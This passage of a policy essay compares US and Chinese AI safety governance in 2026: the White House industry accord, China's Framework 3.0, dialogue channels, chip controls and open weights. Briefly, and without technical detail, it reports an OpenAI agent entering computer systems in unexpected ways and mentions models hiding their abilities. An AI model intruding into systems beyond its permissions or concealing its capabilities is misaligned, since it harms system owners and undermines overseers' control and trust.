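The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model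 safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet tested anything.

The controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The OpenAI agent did this in July, and Chinese officials described the same behaviour in Framework 3.0. Both governments may simply be reacting to the same kind of incident, as they did with cloned voices.

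A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers largely choose their own risk thresholds.

| Measure | What it asks for | Binding? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Tests before a public launch | Yes | Mostly tests content, and misses in-house use |
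| China's Framework 3.0 | Controls on misuse, agents and loss of control | No | Regular professional testing is incomplete |
| California's law | Published safety framework, incident reports | Yes | Developers set their own thresholds |
| White House accord | Safety team, outside auditor, minimum controls | No | No date for finishing an audit |

### Alarm without a victim

The accord fits poorly with the argument about visible victims, because Americans became alarmed before any AI disaster. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also describes weeks in which prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation.

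An insider who resigns to warn the public can partly make up for the lack of a victim. Most people cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can understand that someone gave up a well-paid job to say it is. The resignation also gives journalists a person to interview and a company to question.

The timing is weak evidence that public alarm helped bring about the accord. The July incident gave officials their own reason to act, and the companies may have hoped that voluntary promises would spare them stricter laws. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

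China has had no similarly prominent resignation. A Chinese employee who publicly called a new model a threat to humanity might become a target of the campaign against hyping negative information around product launches. Chinese scientists can warn officials privately, and the recent frameworks suggest that some officials are listening. But if officials ignore private advice, that advice doesn't give the public a reason to keep pressing them.

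### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is common diplomatic wording. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls the September discussions the countries' first AI dialogue, but officials had already held one round in Geneva in May 2024.

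Xi Jinping then visited Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) covers the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, in which Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

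*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Developers in both countries might then look for the same dangers in similar ways, which would be a practical form of norm convergence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take "major military actions" on its own. This pledge is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But no public text defines a major action, and Bessent did not mention any exchange of testing methods in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should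 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The warning channel is also vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company's system, as OpenAI's agent did in July, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether to call it an accident, and American officials would have to believe them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency.

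Scientists have found it easier to agree. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, endorsed red lines for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025. Framework 3.0 covers many of the same dangers, so these exchanges may have influenced Chinese officials, though the officials could also have learned of these dangers from published research.

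### What pulls the countries apart

Competition gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to avoid burdensome safeguards, since each can argue that stricter rules at home would only help the other. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. TC260's Framework 3.0 also puts innovation first, though it calls for giving development and safety equal weight.

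Chip controls make this worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent defended America's lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese officials who see "safety" as an excuse for holding China back will be less willing to trust American test results.

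The controls may have some safety benefits if they slow the development of dangerous models. But a developer short of chips may also run fewer safety tests, since testing uses the same computers as training and serving customers.

Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them privately. Roytburg describes Beijing using such models to win friends abroad. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. The new framework prohibits certain uses of downloaded open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but someone planning an attack will ignore these prohibitions.

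Open weights also weaken every kind of pressure that worked in earlier cases. ByteDance could stop Jimeng from accepting photographs of real people within hours because it ran the model on its own servers. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, even if the public, a court or the CAC demands it. Pressure would have to come before release, when the public knows least about the model.

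Distrust makes it harder for the two governments to share their testing, because a thorough test for cyberattack skills reveals what a model can do and perhaps how to make it do so. Each would like to see the other's results but has good reason to keep its own secret. They could start by sharing general methods that would reveal less, such as how to check whether a model is hiding its abilities.

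### Whether Chinese practice is catching up with the talk

People who think China is starting to address severe AI risks can cite statements by its top leader. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Xi's call for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants an international agreement, so it has a reason to pick encouraging statements, and a leader can easily give a speech without acting on it.

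Still, by September TC260 had put much of the wording of Xi's speech, almost phrase for phrase, into the framework's principle on preventing loss of control. Companies and regulators can therefore expect officials to take that risk seriously, even if nobody has yet told them what a model must do to pass.

Sceptics reply that Chinese agencies repeat a leader's words after every important speech. They also point out that the main framework is voluntary, that an official admits testing is incomplete, and that developers keep releasing models whose safeguards users can remove. No Chinese developer is known to have cancelled a release because a model came too close to a red line.

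The sceptics are right about practice so far, though much of their criticism also applies to the American accord. But Chinese guidance on loss of control has become far more specific in two years, which suggests that officials don't regard the subject only as diplomacy. They would show more commitment by changing the filing standard to make developers test whether their models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, with a much stricter limit than one bad answer in ten. The CAC could make that change without a disaster, a public outcry or an agreement with Washington.
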